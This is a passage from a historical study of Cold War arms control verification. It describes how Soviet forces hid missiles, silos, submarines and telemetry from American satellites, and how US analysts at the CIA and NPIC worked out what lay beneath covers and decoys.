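A cover works at any hour, so the people under it don't need to know when a satellite is coming. But the cover itself appears in the photographs, and analysts may wonder what is underneath. Soviet covers ranged from nets over single vehicles to construction halls for whole submarines.

### Paint and nets

An analyst recognizes a truck or an aircraft partly by its edges, and camouflage paint makes those edges harder to follow by breaking them up with patches of contrasting color. Beaumont quotes Soviet military psychologists who described the aim as removing the boundary between an object and its background. Paint doesn't hide the object's shadow, however, and it has to suit the season. During the siege of Leningrad, Soviet crews painted some ships white.

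A net can hide both an object and its shadow. Drawings in Beaumont's study show a flat net stretched overhead, a net sloping to the ground, upright screens along a road, and standing trees tied together. Crews often added cut branches. By the early 1980s, Soviet ground troops also had covers that scattered radar waves.

Nets work best on small, movable objects. They can hide what type of missile is on a truck, or whether a truck is there. They are much less useful for hiding a site's roads and fences, which would need kilometers of netting.

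### What American officials knew in 1975

Washington knew about these covers by the time the National Security Council met on 5 March 1975. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Ford, lists canvas and netting over equipment, launch pads and revetments (protective earth walls) at the Plesetsk and Kapustin Yar test ranges. It also describes sheds built over the rail spurs at a missile factory, "clearly intended to deny photographic coverage". Missiles could then leave the factory by train unseen.

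National Security Council minutes include an example of how well a net could work. CIA director Colby showed Ford a photograph of a net over a revetment and said the net had since come down. Ford asked what that had revealed. "Just a revetment," said Colby's colleague Duckett. Whatever had been under the net was movable, so American analysts knew where the Soviets had hidden something but not what it was.

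Kissinger reported that in at least one case, Soviet officials answered an American complaint by saying they could not find the activity in question. They may have been stalling, or they may not have known about it. Colby recalled that the Soviet military once complained that American officers were sharing too many military secrets with American civilians.

### A silo from clearing to closed lid

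To build a silo in a group like those at Yoshkar-Ola, crews first clear the ground, lay an access road and put up a fence. No practical cover hides this work, and the road and fence stay for as long as the silo is in use.

A roof over the shaft can hide its width and depth during excavation, but an analyst can still see the heap of earth or the trucks that carry it away. A shaft 30 meters deep and 10 meters across would produce about 2,400 cubic meters of earth, or 240 loads for a truck that carries ten cubic meters.

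A silo's exact dimensions are easier to hide, and the Interim Agreement limited increases in them. Duckett told Ford that the Soviets had deepened some silos for the SS-19 by 15 percent. Kissinger remarked that Brezhnev had denied every method of enlarging a silo except digging deeper, which was the one the Soviets had used. American agencies evidently had some way to estimate depth, but an error of a few percent could change whether they judged a silo legal.

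Large parts, such as the door and sections of the shaft's lining, arrive by rail and continue by road. A shed over the railhead can hide the unloading, which takes hours or days for each shipment. Builders can keep the parts out of sight for longer by also storing them indoors. But the railhead and the road from it to the silo remain in view throughout.

A cover is most useful during fitting out, when crews install cables and equipment in the shaft. A Soviet net or shelter could hide this work for weeks, as the American shelters over Minuteman silos did, or for months if nobody objected. The cover might conceal which missile the silo was for, but analysts had already counted the silo by then.

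Once a silo is in operation, its lid permanently hides the missile, so the IIIX control silos worried Washington. Colby said crews might strip out the control equipment and install a missile in about six months. He estimated that there could be about 150 of these silos if the Soviets built one for every group. Ford asked whether the United States would detect six months of work, but censors removed the answer from the released minutes.

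Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of SALT, wanted proof that these silos held no missiles. Duckett said the United States could not get it. General Brown doubted that the silos were a disguise, because the Soviets had spent so much on tunnels, underground buildings and electronics for them. He argued from motive and cost because no photograph could show what was under a closed lid.

### A submarine from hull section to patrol

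A shipyard can build many submarines in the same hall, so a new boat usually requires no clearing or excavation, the two stages of silo construction that are hardest to hide from analysts.

The first chance to see a submarine may come when workers move large hull sections across the yard. Each move takes hours or days, and a section may then wait outside for longer. The United States complained about covers over hull sections at Severodvinsk, the White Sea shipyard where the Soviet Union built missile submarines. In a partly censored exchange, apparently about these covers, Duckett told Ford they were "not very effective concealment". Schlesinger was less sure and said the Soviets were "playing a shell game".

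The hall's roof can hide how many hulls are under construction, how long they are and how many launch tubes they have for a year or more. Analysts can still measure the hall to work out the maximum number of hulls that fit inside, and they can watch how often a finished one comes out.

The hall hides a missile submarine only until launch. The submarine is more than 100 meters long, and once it is in the water, satellites can photograph the hatches over its launch tubes. Fitting out then continues at a quay, often for months. A covered berth could hide some of this work, as the American delegation had feared in 1972.

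Changes made under a roof can also become visible later. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) discusses a Yankee-class missile submarine that the Soviets had converted to carry cruise missiles. The conversion made the submarine longer, which analysts could measure without having seen the work.

Satellites can't photograph a submarine while it is underwater on patrol, but by then the other side has counted its launch tubes. A building hall therefore delays the count by a year or more but does little to change the final number. The delay still mattered under the Interim Agreement, which also limited launchers on submarines under construction.

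### Shelters for mobile missiles

A mobile missile needs no shaft. Its launcher is a large truck that carries, raises and fires it, and the truck doesn't have to come out of a building at a predictable time. It can park under trees or any large enough roof. CIA's *Mobile Missile-Related Activity at Plesetsk Missile/Space Test Center SSM, USSR* (1980) says that vehicles were "almost impossible to detect" once they entered the forest there.

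The bases were much easier to find. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Soviet SS-16/-20 Trends and Developments October 1976–February 1978* (1978) describes ten bases under construction for the mobile SS-20. Six were at or near dismantled launch sites for the SS-7, an old ICBM, and the other four were at sites for an older medium-range missile. All ten had the same three types of garage, with one, three or eleven bays.

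The single-bay garages housed the launchers. Their roofs slid open, presumably so that a crew could raise and fire the missile without driving out. The sliding roofs made the garages easy to recognize, because no ordinary Soviet garage had one. The first bases had six of these garages each, and later ones had nine.

Satellites photographed the garage parts outdoors at a factory in Bryansk, so analysts could see them even before builders assembled the garages. A complete garage needed two fixed end sections and eight sliding roof panels. Analysts once counted 20 end sections and 158 panels, enough for ten garages and the roof panels of nine more. In a later report, the CIA predicted that 38 bases would eventually have 345 single-bay garages, about nine per base.

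Counting garages was a reasonable way to estimate the number of launchers if each garage held one and the Soviets kept no others elsewhere. But analysts could not confirm either assumption from a photograph of a closed roof. Launchers also left their bases to train, and CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* mentions an exercise in which analysts saw parts of two SS-20 regiments in the field. Crews seem to have taken more care to hide missiles when moving them from trains to trucks. At three of the bases, they had put sheds or canvas-covered frames over the railway lines.

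The garages raised another problem once the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25, a mobile ICBM. Under the SALT I procedures, the Soviets could not use the buildings left at dismantled SS-7 sites to support ICBMs, so a garage there could legally hold an SS-20 but not an SS-25. In 1985 the White House found no violation at two former SS-7 sites where the Soviets were building mobile missile bases, but it worried about how they would use the buildings later.

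The next American compliance report accused the Soviets of hiding two test silos and a launcher in a single-bay garage at Plesetsk, in connection with the SS-25. According to Gertz (1986), a press account of the report, Soviet officials had told American negotiators in 1984 that their forces had strict orders not to conceal missiles or launchers.

### The SS-16 and its resemblance to the SS-20

The longest argument about a hidden mobile missile concerned the SS-16, a three-stage ICBM that the Soviet Union tested at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, from 1972 to April 1976. The SS-20 consisted of the SS-16's first two stages and did not count under SALT because of its shorter range.

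This made both missiles harder to monitor. Their support vehicles were apparently the same, so a photograph of a convoy or a garage might not show which missile it served. Critics also feared that Soviet crews could quickly turn SS-20s into ICBMs in a crisis by adding the third stage. Kissinger had told the National Security Council in March 1975 that the first problem was "how to count the 20" and the second was what to do if the Soviets deployed it under nets.

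The SALT II negotiators avoided the counting problem by banning the SS-16. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy it, and specifically not to produce its third stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argues that the test ban was the most valuable part, because the third stage had failed repeatedly and Soviet engineers could not perfect it without more flights.

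But the Soviets kept the SS-16s they had already built for testing. The Federation, which supported arms control, estimated that between 40 and 200 of them, probably closer to 40, were in a warehouse at Plesetsk. It was therefore legal to keep SS-16s at Plesetsk, but not for a military unit to have them ready to fire.

### What satellites showed at Plesetsk

In July 1974 analysts saw five SS-16 vehicles under canvas in a forest clearing. The CIA's 1980 report calls the concealment during the missile's development "unprecedented". Construction continued after the flight tests ended. By early 1978 Plesetsk had two mobile missile facilities, each with six single-bay garages. The garages had ordinary roofs, unlike those at SS-20 bases. One eleven-bay garage was six meters deeper than any at the other sites, and NPIC analysts thought the extra depth might be a sign of the SS-16.

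In mid-1979, around the time Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, satellites photographed groups of soldiers at both facilities. At one of them, vehicle tracks led into at least two bays of a large garage. Crews also put up a drive-through wooden shelter at the edge of the trees, across the road from the clearing where the SS-16 vehicles had stood in 1974, and closed its open sides with canvas. Tracks led up to the shelter and probably through it. Similar tracks appeared in the snow the following spring, but the only vehicle analysts ever saw there was a bus.

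They inferred that troops occupied both facilities and were training with mobile missile equipment, but had no direct evidence that either was an operational base. The 1980 report suggests that crews might have been practicing, checking equipment or preparing for a future missile. It adds that the lack of launcher sightings was "not surprising", given the forest and frequent cloud. That explanation was fair, but it also meant that more photographs without launchers would do little to disprove a deployment.

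### How firmly Washington made the charge

Some senators were certain that the Soviets had secretly deployed SS-16s at Plesetsk, and a list of accusations in the Congressional Record gives the number as 100 to 200. The Reagan administration at first disagreed. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official and a critic of SALT, said in 1982 that the claim "goes beyond the evidence available to us". The Defense Department wrote in reply to a senator's question in March 1983 that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk.

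Ten months later the administration told Congress that the activities at Plesetsk were a "probable violation". It called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and said that no definitive conclusion was possible (Reagan Library, 1984). It was more confident about the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which it described as "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty. Because the Senate had not ratified SALT II, the administration also treated any deployment after 1981 as a breach of a political commitment rather than of law.

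The Federation objected that nothing public had changed since the Pentagon's denial. The administration may have had new secret evidence. It may also have applied a lower standard, since "probable violation" is a weaker claim than that the missiles were operational. In February 1985 the White House repeated the finding in almost the same words, locating the activity in four areas historically associated with the SS-16. Reagan's covering letter to Congress, in the Reagan Library (1985), said that the Soviets had "probably violated" the ban but left out the ambiguity.

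According to Gertz, the next report said that the Soviets were probably removing SS-16 missiles and equipment from Plesetsk, and treated this as evidence of deployment. But the missiles could have been leaving a warehouse, where the treaty allowed the Soviets to keep them.

Later information favors the charge, though not the senators' numbers. According to the missile-history website Missilery.info, the first two SS-16 regiments went on combat duty at Plesetsk on 21 February 1976, more than three years before SALT II. The site lists seven regiments in all, apparently with six launchers each. Two regiments of six would match the two facilities that American analysts saw, each with six single-bay garages. The site is a secondary source, and other histories say the Soviet Union canceled the missile after its last test flight. If the site is right, at least 12 launchers were on duty at Plesetsk,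 and the seven regiments had no more than 42 altogether.

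## Dummy sites, radio silence and encoded missile tests

At Plesetsk, American analysts could see the garages but not what was in them. With a decoy, an analyst can see what looks like a missile or a radar but has to decide whether it is real. By the 1960s the United States was recording Soviet radio signals as well as taking photographs, so a good decoy had to imitate the real equipment's signals as well as its appearance. Soviet forces also had to control what their real equipment transmitted, including the measurements that missiles radioed to the ground during test flights.

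### What a decoy has to match

In 1943, dummy guns made from tractor wheels and painted poles fooled German bomber crews, who saw them only briefly. But satellite analysts can compare photographs taken over months or years. If the snow on a missile site's access road stays unbroken all winter, the site looks abandoned, however realistic the missiles are. A convincing dummy therefore needs vehicle tracks, deliveries and people. It also has to change as a real site would, starting with construction, which takes two years or more for a group of silos.

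Each additional type of sensor gives the deceiver more to imitate. Some of the heat-emitting dummies that Beaumont describes also produced a magnetic field, and crews could lay out clusters of lights to resemble factories or military bases at night. The deception also had to fit what the enemy expected of Soviet forces, because even a perfect copy of a missile would fool nobody if it stood where Soviet forces, following their doctrine, would never put one.

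Each new sensor makes every dummy more expensive, because crews have to add and maintain whatever that sensor would detect at a real site. It also gives analysts another chance to detect the dummy. If a dummy has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent checks, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Once analysts expose one dummy, they also know what to look for in the others.

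Crews can make a dummy site convincing with less effort by making the real site more like it. For example, if the real radars are silent, a dummy radar doesn't have to transmit.

### Dummy positions for air defense

In the 1966 article that set out the satellite warning scheme, General Sozinov recommended dummy positions partly because hiding the real ones often failed. Roads gave away every large air defense installation, and crews could conceal only short stretches of road. Dummy positions could at least confuse an enemy about the layout of the whole system.

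He wanted crews to build the dummies at the same time as the real positions, and far enough away that a nuclear strike on a dummy would not destroy a real one. Special camouflage groups would maintain the dummies, and people and vehicles would move around them during satellite passes.

Sozinov was more cautious about inflatable mock-ups of weapons. He thought troops should set them up only when war seemed likely, because in peacetime they were expensive and someone on the ground might notice them. A person on a nearby road might recognize a mock-up that looks real from orbit. His advice matters for SALT because the two countries were monitoring the agreements in peacetime.

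The article also suggests that Soviet troops were short of good dummies. Sozinov wrote that supplying them with working imitations of missile equipment, aircraft and vehicles had become very important. He complained that new camouflage equipment often became obsolete soon after the forces adopted it.

### Silent radars and noisy dummies

A radar can be detected whenever it transmits. Sozinov believed that American "Ferret" satellites could determine a transmitter's purpose and location, and he was broadly right. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a history published by the US National Security Agency, reports that in the 1960s the GRAB and POPPY satellites collected signals from Soviet air defense radars that showed the radars' locations and capabilities.

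Sozinov proposed that while a signals satellite passed over, crews at real sites would turn off unneeded radars, postpone servicing that involved transmitting, and keep new models of equipment silent. When the unit's command post signaled, crews at the dummy positions would turn on obsolete radars, so the satellite would record air defense signals coming from the wrong places.

An old radar emits an old type of signal, so it could imitate an old missile battery but probably not a new one. Sozinov also wanted cheap simulators that could work in several modes and over a wide range of frequencies. He called their development "very much a burning question", which suggests the forces did not yet have them.

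Silence at the real sites had a more serious drawback, because a radar that is off can't detect aircraft. The general acknowledged that restrictions on new equipment reduced combat readiness. As a compromise, he recommended that the radar troops keep watch during satellite passes mainly with obsolete sets. He also recommended lining the walls and ceilings of missile repair shops with brass grids, so that technicians could test electronics without the signals escaping.

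Keeping a radar silent during every satellite pass would not have hidden it from American aircraft, which could listen at other times. Sozinov himself warned that aircraft remained important for reconnaissance.

### Dummies under a limit on launchers

There is better evidence of Soviet decoys from the Second World War than from the SALT years. According to Beaumont, decoy fires and dummy aircraft did more to protect Moscow from German night raids in 1941 than the attempt to disguise the city's streets. In 1942, a dummy front line in the Caucasus drew considerable German fire.

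Beaumont notes that Western observers had thought Soviet decoys of strategic weapons possible since the 1950s, but their suspicion doesn't show that any decoy existed. Sozinov's article is better evidence of what Soviet officers wanted, but it is a proposal and deals with air defense. Stories about dummy missile sites and submarines are hearsay if they come from an unnamed analyst and no photograph, document or named participant supports them.

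SALT also gave the Soviet Union a good reason not to build dummy silos. The Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from starting additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so a new dummy that fooled American analysts would have looked like a violation. When the analysts saw the unfamiliar IIIX silos in 1973, Soviet officials had to explain that these were control centers. The United States did not close the matter until early 1977.

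In 1975 the Soviet delegation asked about 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, all out of service since 1966. Sidney Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that the Soviets were not really worried about the launchers and mainly wanted to match the American complaints with some of their own. The United States still had to supply details of the launchers' condition, and the SALT II negotiators wrote a specific exemption for them into the treaty.

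Decoys made more sense for protecting missiles from attack, where the aim was to hide which shelters held missiles. The example with the best cost estimates is an American plan to move 310 new MX missiles secretly among 5,500 concrete shelters, at a cost of about $35 billion. When the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined the plan in 1979, it assumed that the Soviet Union would have 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead ICBMs and would use some of them against older American silos. Under those assumptions, about 100 of the MX missiles would survive.

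The result depended on the Soviets being unable to tell full shelters from empty ones. A sensor that could pick out the full shelters would have let them ignore the other 5,190 and aim only 620 warheads at the complex, two for each missile. The CBO assumed that 85 percent of Soviet warheads would work. If every working warhead destroyed its target, the expected number of surviving missiles would be 310 × 0.15², or about seven. The United States never built the system.

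### What missile telemetry revealed

Engineers usually can't recover a missile after a test flight, so onboard instruments measure its performance and radio the measurements, called telemetry, to the ground. Anyone in range with a suitable receiver can record them too.

American stations, ships and aircraft recorded signals from Soviet missile tests throughout the Cold War. Bernard describes a system called HARDBALL on Shemya Island, Alaska, which recorded signals from Soviet ICBMs as they came down on the Kamchatka peninsula. Analysts wanted to know what fuel a missile used, how far it could fly, how much it could carry, and how accurate it was.

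The recordings were unlabeled, so analysts first had to recognize a signal as telemetry and match it to a particular test. Most signals had many channels, so analysts then had to work out which measurement each channel carried and how Soviet engineers had coded it.

A simple calculation shows how useful one channel could be. Above the atmosphere, an accelerometer on a missile under power measures the engine's thrust, F, divided by the missile's mass, m:

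a = F / m

If the thrust is 100,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 25 m/s², the mass at that moment is 4,000 kg. Near the end of powered flight, most of the fuel is gone, so the remaining mass is mainly the last stage and its payload. An analyst who can estimate the mass of the empty stage can subtract it to estimate the mass of the payload.

Such figures mattered more under SALT II than under the launcher limits of 1972, because SALT II also depended on missile characteristics that a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show. The treaty used launch weight and throw-weight (roughly, the payload a missile can carry) to separate light ICBMs from heavy ones, and it prohibited tests of existing ICBMs with more warheads than they had already carried.

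Bernard stresses that no single kind of sensor could answer all the questions, and that analysts combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical observations. If the telemetry became unreadable, they could still learn something about a flight, but with less detail and less confidence.

### Encrypted tests and the SALT II compromise

Encryption makes telemetry unreadable to anyone without the key. American receivers could still record the signal, but analysts could not extract the measurements.

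The Interim Agreement's ban on deliberate concealment did not mention telemetry. In its July 1979 report, reprinted by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the State Department said that encrypting telemetry would violate the agreement if it impeded verification, but had not so far been considered to do so. The report listed encryption among the matters Washington had not raised with Moscow as SALT I compliance questions.

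A press report from the period, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, says instead that the United States did raise encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission. The State Department's version is more likely to be right, because Graybeal's list of the eight American complaints doesn't include encryption either. The reporter may have confused the commission with the SALT II negotiations, where the Americans did raise it.

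The Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from a missile test on 29 July 1978, and the two governments spent months arguing over what SALT II should permit. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance discussed the issue with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 23 December and reported the conversation that day in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. Vance wrote that he had told Gromyko the encryption used in July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. By his account, Gromyko "did not contradict" him and promised to recommend a modified text to the Politburo.

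This was weaker than an agreement that the July encryption would be illegal. Graybeal later warned senators, in another context, not to take the other side's silence about a statement as agreement.

That same month, while Vance was negotiating, the Soviet Union encrypted signals from a test of its largest ICBM, the SS-18. The news reached the American press partly through an aide who was critical of SALT II, according to *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*. The administration then told Moscow that it would treat such encryption under the new treaty as a violation. Officials said the Soviets had not yet replied, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*.

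SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, generally allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry. It prohibited deliberate denial of telemetry, by encryption or other means, only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

Encrypting a signal was therefore legal only if the other side did not need the information in it to verify the treaty. A temperature reading from a fuel tank might be irrelevant, while an acceleration reading could help show a missile's throw-weight. But American analysts could not tell from an encrypted channel which kind of measurement it carried. Soviet officials could also argue that American radars already provided the necessary information.

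To win the argument, American officials might have had to explain which measurements they used and why other sensors could not replace them. Graybeal called this a "slippery slope", because each explanation could help the Soviets better hide the next test. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer who refused to support SALT II called the encryption clause a "Catch 22".

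A ban on all encryption would have avoided the question of what the Americans needed, because they would have had to show only that a signal was encrypted. Even that could have been difficult if the Soviets used an unfamiliar code.

In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* went further than the State Department had, arguing that encryption violated the SALT I agreements as well as the Soviet commitment to observe SALT II. The SALT I charge is weaker, because the United States could count silos without telemetry. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan cited encryption among the violations when he abandoned SALT II in 1986.

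In 1991, START I limited encryption and required each government to hand over tapes of all the telemetry broadcast during designated missile tests. A government no longer had to prove that it needed a particular measurement to get it.

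## How US imagery analysts adapted

American analysts seldom had to rely on a single photograph, which would show almost nothing under a net or a closed silo lid. By the mid-1970s they had more than ten years of film of the main Soviet missile complexes. They could often work out what a covered object was from what had stood there before, what had arrived by rail and where the roads led. They did much of this work at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which the CIA ran with staff from the armed services.

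### Knowing where to look

The Soviet Union covered more than 22 million square kilometers, and a satellite like Gambit photographed only a tiny part of it in detail, so analysts had to choose its targets. Smith writes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the CIA turned to satellites and other remote sensors because Soviet restrictions on travel and foreign contacts left spies with too little access to weapons sites. Older kinds of intelligence still helped analysts decide where to point the cameras.

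US analysts used mailing addresses as clues to where the Soviets were deploying ICBMs. CIA (1961) lists "masking addresses" next to suspected areas in its evidence on these deployments. A masking address hid an installation behind the name of a distant city. For example, the missile test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan had the address Tashkent-90, although Tashkent is hundreds of kilometers away. Such an address suggested that something secret existed but gave only a rough idea of where.

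Analysts narrowed their search by following railways, because the first Soviet ICBM was so large that crews could move it only by rail. In August 1957, before there were any satellites, the CIA sent a U-2 along the railway lines of Kazakhstan to look for the test range, and the plane photographed it at Tyuratam.

Analysts also used human sources. German prisoners of war and engineers who came home in the 1950s described factories where they had worked. Later defectors and emigrants did the same, though their information was often years old. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, supplied missile manuals in 1961 and 1962. Analysts used them during the Cuban missile crisis to judge how close the launch sites were to being ready.

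Radio signals from test flights alerted analysts to a new missile before it was deployed. Analysts could then study the test range, where Soviet engineers usually built the first example of a new silo, and learn what to look for elsewhere. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*, an estimate from the early 1970s, reports new silos in two basic sizes at the Tyuratam test range and at several operational complexes.

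Smith notes that American agencies still disagreed in October 1964 about how many ICBM sites the Soviets had deployed, partly because better collection had given them more information to interpret in different ways.

### Old photographs and standard layouts

When new film arrived, NPIC's analysts first looked for urgent changes and left detailed study for later. They compared each site with earlier pictures of it. CIA's *Construction Status of Soviet Single Silo ICBM Sites* (1966) reports construction progress in 169 pages. Analysts also compared sites with one another. CIA's *Soviet Type IIIA ICBM Sites* (1964) responds to a request to look for differences among all the sites of one hardened type.

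These comparisons worked because Soviet builders repeated their designs. An American study of early silo sites known as Type III describes a racetrack-shaped road about 850 feet (260 m) long at each site. At two of the sites, a short spur might branch off to one silo. Deployment reports included a chart of typical launch-site layouts, so an analyst who found a new clearing in the forest could compare it with known types.

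Analysts used small changes to tell whether a site was in use. Vehicles leave tracks, especially in fresh snow. Snow melts sooner on the roof of a heated building than on an empty one, and a buried steam pipe can melt a dark line in the snow above it. Soil from a freshly filled cable trench differs in tone from the ground around it, and the difference can last until plants grow back.

The same methods helped analysts check that the Soviets were dismantling old launchers as SALT I required. CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* covers 67 launchers that the Soviets should have finished dismantling by early October 1976. They had fully followed the agreed procedures for at least 39. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but crews had not yet removed some equipment and parts. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that checking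 every detail at nearly demolished sites was a poor use of analysts' time.

Analysts also caught at least one decoy. In March 1975 Colby showed the National Security Council a photograph of a rubber dummy submarine with a bend in it. "It's designed to go around curves," he joked. A steel hull doesn't bend, so one photograph taken while the dummy was bent was enough to expose it. Colby thought it was probably meant to mislead bombers, while Duckett suggested it might be part of a test. Analysts had earlier seen wooden submarines, and later saw them in pieces on the shore.

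Equipment in transit could be easier to identify than equipment on site. Soviet factories shipped each type of aircraft in crates of a particular size and shape, and analysts learned to recognize the crates, a skill they called "crateology". On 28 September 1962 American aircraft photographed the freighter *Kasimov* on its way to Cuba with ten large crates on deck. Analysts recognized the crates from earlier Soviet deliveries to other countries and concluded that they held Il-28 bombers.

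All these methods worked best on things analysts had seen before. Perry warned that some activity might escape notice because it looked ordinary, and that small changes over a long time would be hard to detect and interpret.

### Why roads gave sites away

General Sozinov, whose 1966 article proposed the satellite warning scheme, called roads "the main revealing features of all large-scale air defense installations". He knew the problem from Moscow, which the Soviets had surrounded in the 1950s with 56 anti-aircraft missile sites in two rings, linked by roads built for the purpose. At each site the access roads to the launchers formed a herringbone pattern that anyone could recognize from above, even if the crew covered the missiles with nets.

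Roads are difficult to hide because they are long and have to stay open to traffic. Crews could conceal only short stretches, so Sozinov recommended making new roads look ordinary by joining them to the existing network, with as few forks, crossroads and dead ends as possible. A hard-surfaced road that leaves a highway and stops in a forest has no obvious civilian purpose, but one that continues to a village might.

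This advice was useful only before construction, so Sozinov wanted camouflage specialists to help choose sites, using aerial photographs and radar maps of the terrain. Builders would get camouflage instructions before they started, and the forces would not accept a new site until the camouflage was finished. He thought the procedure should be legally binding, which suggests it was not yet compulsory in 1966. By then the Soviets had already laid out many of their ICBM complexes, and the Americans had photographed them.

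He also put the ground resolution of American photographic satellites at 1 to 2 meters. Gambit's resolution was already about 0.6 meters, so camouflage designed to his figure might have failed against it.

### The value of watching construction

Finished military structures can look alike even when they serve different purposes. At hardened sites for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, the study of early silo sites found a fourth shaft, probably an entrance, behind the control bunker. Once complete, it looked identical to the missile silos in front of it, so an analyst who first saw the finished site could easily have counted one launcher too many.

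The differences were visible during construction. Analysts could see how wide a hole was, whether a tunnel or cable trench led to it, and what parts lay beside it. In photographs of three complexes, Kostroma, Olovyannaya and Svobodnyy, CIA analysts noticed many hollow, square objects near unfinished silos of one type. They concluded that the builders were probably topping these silos with prefabricated parts, which would later be hidden underground.

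Concealment also had to work every time during construction. If a satellite took one clear photograph of an excavation, US analysts still had it after the Soviets covered the site or camouflaged the finished silo.

### Measuring from scale and shadow

To measure an object, an analyst first needs the scale of the photograph. For a camera pointing straight down, the scale is the focal length divided by the altitude. The last version of Corona had a focal length of 0.61 meters. From 150 km up, that gives:

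0.61 / 150,000 ≈ 1 / 246,000

A shadow 0.1 millimeters long on the film was therefore about 24.6 meters long on the ground. The date, time and place of the photograph give the sun's angle above the horizon. If the ground is level and the sun is 30 degrees up, the height of the building that casts the shadow is:

h = 24.6 m × tan 30° ≈ 14.2 m

The precision of the height estimate depends on how sharply the film shows the end of the shadow. An error of 1.8 meters in the shadow's length, about the best resolution Corona achieved, would change the calculated height by about 1 meter. With the sun at 15 degrees, the same building would cast a 53-meter shadow, and the same error would change the calculated height by only half a meter. Low winter sun is therefore better for measuring heights, though it leaves less light for photography.

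Analysts could also use stereo pairs. From 1962 Corona carried two cameras, one tilted 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back, so it photographed each place from two angles. When an analyst viewed one picture with each eye, buildings and piles of earth appeared to rise from the ground and excavations appeared to sink into it. The 14-meter building would shift by about 7.6 meters between the two pictures, which gives a second way to calculate its height. A shape painted on the ground would look flat.

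Neither method works well on a deep, narrow shaft. At Moscow's latitude the sun never rises much above 58 degrees, so in a shaft 10 meters wide, sunlight reaches at most about 16 meters down the wall. If the shaft is 30 meters deep, the bottom 14 meters are always dark. American agencies still believed that some silos had become 15 percent deeper, which would be 4.5 meters for a shaft of that size. They may have measured or counted the sections of lining before crews lowered them in, which is another reason to watch construction closely.

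Missiles were harder to measure than buildings. The Soviets began testing the SS-19 in April 1973, but Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that analysts could not determine its volume with any precision until later. Washington did not raise the matter until early 1975. Part of the difficulty was that a cylinder's volume depends on the square of its diameter, so an analyst who overestimates the diameter by 10 percent overestimates the volume by 21 percent. The disputed increase in volume over the older missile was only about 50 percent.

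### Film, heat and radar

Ordinary black-and-white film showed the finest detail, and analysts used it for most of their work. Color film lost some sharpness but made it easier to tell a painted surface from its surroundings. Soviet factories made this easier still by painting equipment a single shade of green. Sozinov complained that repainting it in several colors twice a year, for summer and winter, was quite expensive.

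Infrared color film was more useful against nets and cut branches. Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light, which is just beyond visible red. Many green paints do not, and cut branches reflect less as they dry. During the Second World War, the American armed forces began using film that shows this difference. Live plants look bright red on it, while a painted net among them may look blue or purple. Corona carried some color and infrared color film in trials in the late 1960s, and Hexagon later carried some too. The film still needed daylight and clear skies, and paints that reflect near-infrared light as leaves do could defeat it.

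Thermal infrared imaging records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works at night. It may reveal a warm engine under a thin net or a heated building that looks abandoned. But satellites could not do this in useful detail during the SALT years. American early-warning satellites, in service from the start of the 1970s, detected the heat of missile launches but could not show a building. The civilian satellite Landsat 4, launched in 1982, recorded heat in squares 120 meters across. According to unofficial histories, the first American photographic satellite with thermal imaging was an improved KH-11 launched in 1992. Until then, melted snow was often the best sign from orbit that a building was warm.

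Synthetic-aperture radar works at night and through cloud. It can also detect metal under dry cloth, unless the cover reflects or scatters radar waves, as some Soviet covers did by the early 1980s. The United States tested a radar satellite, Quill, in December 1964 but used it only over American territory. It did not launch the first Lacrosse radar satellite until December 1988, so throughout the SALT negotiations analysts usually had to wait for another pass when cloud or long winter nights hid a site.

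### The blinding scare of 1975

New sensors also led to new kinds of mistakes. In 1975, for example, Soviet lasers were suspected of blinding American satellites, which had in fact detected burning gas pipelines. Press accounts said early-warning satellites were among those affected, but the State Department's 1979 report, reprinted by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, says the fires did not affect American monitoring.

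A heat sensor can easily detect a burning gas pipeline. If gas escapes at 100 kilograms a second and all of it burns, the fire produces about 5 gigawatts of heat, more than a large nuclear reactor. The fire should be easy to distinguish from a missile launch, because it stays in one place and can burn for hours, while a rocket moves and its engines shut down within minutes. Ruling out a laser is harder. The government did not publish its reasoning, but an analyst could check whether each source lay on a known pipeline, whether a photograph showed burned ground there, and whether the radiation covered the wide range of wavelengths a fire produces.

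The accusation of blinding persisted after American officials told the press about the fires. In July 1979, the State Department still listed it among the charges that appeared most recently or most often.

### The special-purpose silos

The IIIX silos were the hardest test of these methods under SALT I. In early 1973, analysts saw the Soviets starting to build more silos at their ICBM complexes. If the new silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was already violating the Interim Agreement's ban on new launchers.

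President Nixon raised the matter with Brezhnev in Washington in late June. In the notes exchanged afterward, the Soviets said the silos were launch-control centers. According to the Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded in 1976, some people in Washington already suspected this, but the United States could not confirm it.

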